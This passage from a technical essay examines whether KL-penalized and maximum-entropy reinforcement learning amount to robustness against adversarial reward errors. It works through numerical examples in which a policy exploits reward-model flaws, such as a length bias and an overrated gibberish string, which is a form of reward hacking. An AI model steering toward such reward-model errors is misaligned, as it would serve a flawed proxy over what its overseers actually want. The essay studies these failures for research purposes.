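In the earlier example of two routes, no entropy bonus on the original rewards could produce the best policy, which took the better route 37.5% of the time. But if we replace the rewards with log 0.375 and log 0.625 (−0.981 and −0.470), the MaxEnt policy matches it exactly. The worse route now has the higher reward, and we could find these rewards only by solving the problem first. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge this and call the result a "magical reward function". If the best policy is deterministic, the reward for every other action has to be minus infinity.

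Another result in the paper does not involve an adversary. An agent searches repeatedly for a hidden target without remembering where it has looked. If p(i) is the probability that the target is in place i, the expected number of attempts is Σ p(i)/π(i). The best policy is proportional to √p, which is the MaxEnt policy for the reward ½ log p. For example, if a cookie has a 90% chance of being in the left of two jars, the agent should look there 75% of the time, and it will need 1.6 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that MaxEnt RL may perform well because it always solves some problem of this kind. But any policy that gives every option some probability also solves such a problem, since we can choose p proportional to π².

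The paper also claims, in Theorem B.5, that a single policy based only on the current state can solve any such game, even when the adversary chooses the dynamics. A small counterexample disproves this. Suppose success requires going left twice under one set of dynamics and right twice under another, and the agent can't tell them apart. Tossing a coin once and going the same way both times succeeds half the time under either set of dynamics. A policy that chooses separately at each step can guarantee success only a quarter of the time.

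### When the claim has content

The triviality objection relies on choosing the reward after seeing the policy. If we fix the reward, π0 and β in advance, only one policy has the highest guarantee. With rewards of 2 and 1, a 50/50 reference policy and β = 1, the policy that takes the better action 73.1% of the time guarantees 1.620, while the policy that takes the worse action 90% of the time guarantees 0.732.

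The set of reward changes must also be the same for every policy. When Derman and colleagues express the KL penalty as uncertainty about rewards, they use sets that depend on the policy, as they note themselves. With β included, their adversary can choose any Δ with

Δ(a) ≤ β log(π(a)/π0(a)) for every action a.

Each policy's worst case then equals its penalized score by construction. The same construction would make even a bonus for leaving the reference policy look robust, because reversing the sign on the right side makes the worst case equal to the expected reward plus β KL(π‖π0). No fixed set could produce that result, since a worst case over a fixed set is a minimum of linear functions of the policy and is therefore concave, while expected reward plus KL is not.

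This reply shows that the KL-penalized policy is optimal for a specific worst-case problem. But other convex penalties also give the adversary a fixed set of rewards to choose from, so the existence of an adversary is no reason to prefer KL. The case for KL depends on whether its set matches the errors that reward models make.

### Long answers and rare strings

Korbak and colleagues mention two sources of reward error that make useful test cases. The reward model may learn biases from human annotators, such as a preference for particular varieties of language, and these can affect the scores of ordinary responses. Reward models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, unusual inputs that score higher than they should, which may be text that the reference model would almost never write.

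As an example of the common kind of error, suppose the reference model gives long answers 40% of the time. Long answers have a true reward of 0.7 and short answers 1, but the reward model overrates long answers by 1, scoring them 1.7. With β = 0.5, the adversary can lower the reward for long answers by at most 0.5 × log(1/0.4), or 0.458, which is less than half the actual error. We could bring the error inside the robust set by subtracting a constant from every score, but this would lower the guarantee by at least 0.634. The KL-penalized policy gives long answers 73% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.78, compared with 0.88 for the reference model.

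Suppose the reward model overrates a string of gibberish by 10, so that it scores 10 higher than every other response. If the reference model gives the string a probability of exp(−60), the adversary can cut the string's reward by as much as 30, three times the actual error. The KL-penalized policy produces the string less than once in 10^17 responses, whereas a policy that only maximized the score would always produce it.

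The penalty blocks an error of 10 but not an error of 1, because only the smaller error affects responses that the reference model often gives. The robust set describes isolated adversarial examples reasonably well, but it describes biases about ordinary text poorly.

A larger β would reduce the share of long answers, but it would also make the policy respond much less to correct rewards. Keeping long answers below half of all responses requires a β of at least 1.73. Suppose the reference model gives a different response 10% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 1 higher than the rest. Its share rises to 45% at β = 0.5, but only to 17% at β = 1.73. Correcting the length bias directly, with β still at 0.5, would reduce long answers to 27% and raise the true reward to 0.92. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*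 similarly argues that, once a designer has a robust correction for the proxy, optimizing the corrected reward makes more sense than relying on a KL limit alone.

### Describing, explaining and justifying

The theorem alone lets us call a policy robust, as long as we state the reward, π0, β and the set of changes. That description is true even if no real error falls inside the set.

One way to test why penalized training works is to train with a reward known to be correct. If the penalty still improves the results, by keeping responses varied or training stable, then caution about reward error can't be the reason. Another is to compare penalized and unpenalized policies at the same KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this and found that the penalty didn't improve the gold score. Eysenbach and Levine object to the stability explanation because making a problem easier to optimize doesn't explain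 why the solution to the changed problem should be good for the original one.

To justify a particular β on grounds of caution, a designer would also have to know how large the likely errors are and how often the reference model gives the responses they affect. Hansen and Sargent's method of choosing θ has no equivalent for β.

The rival explanations don't provide a value for β either. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on such settings. In Ortega and Braun's theory, β converts information into effort at a rate that depends on whether a molecule, a coin, a door or a train is being set to a chosen state. The theory doesn't specify a rate for fine-tuning a language model. Designers who try several values of β and keep the one whose results people rate best have a good reason for their choice, whichever explanation is right.
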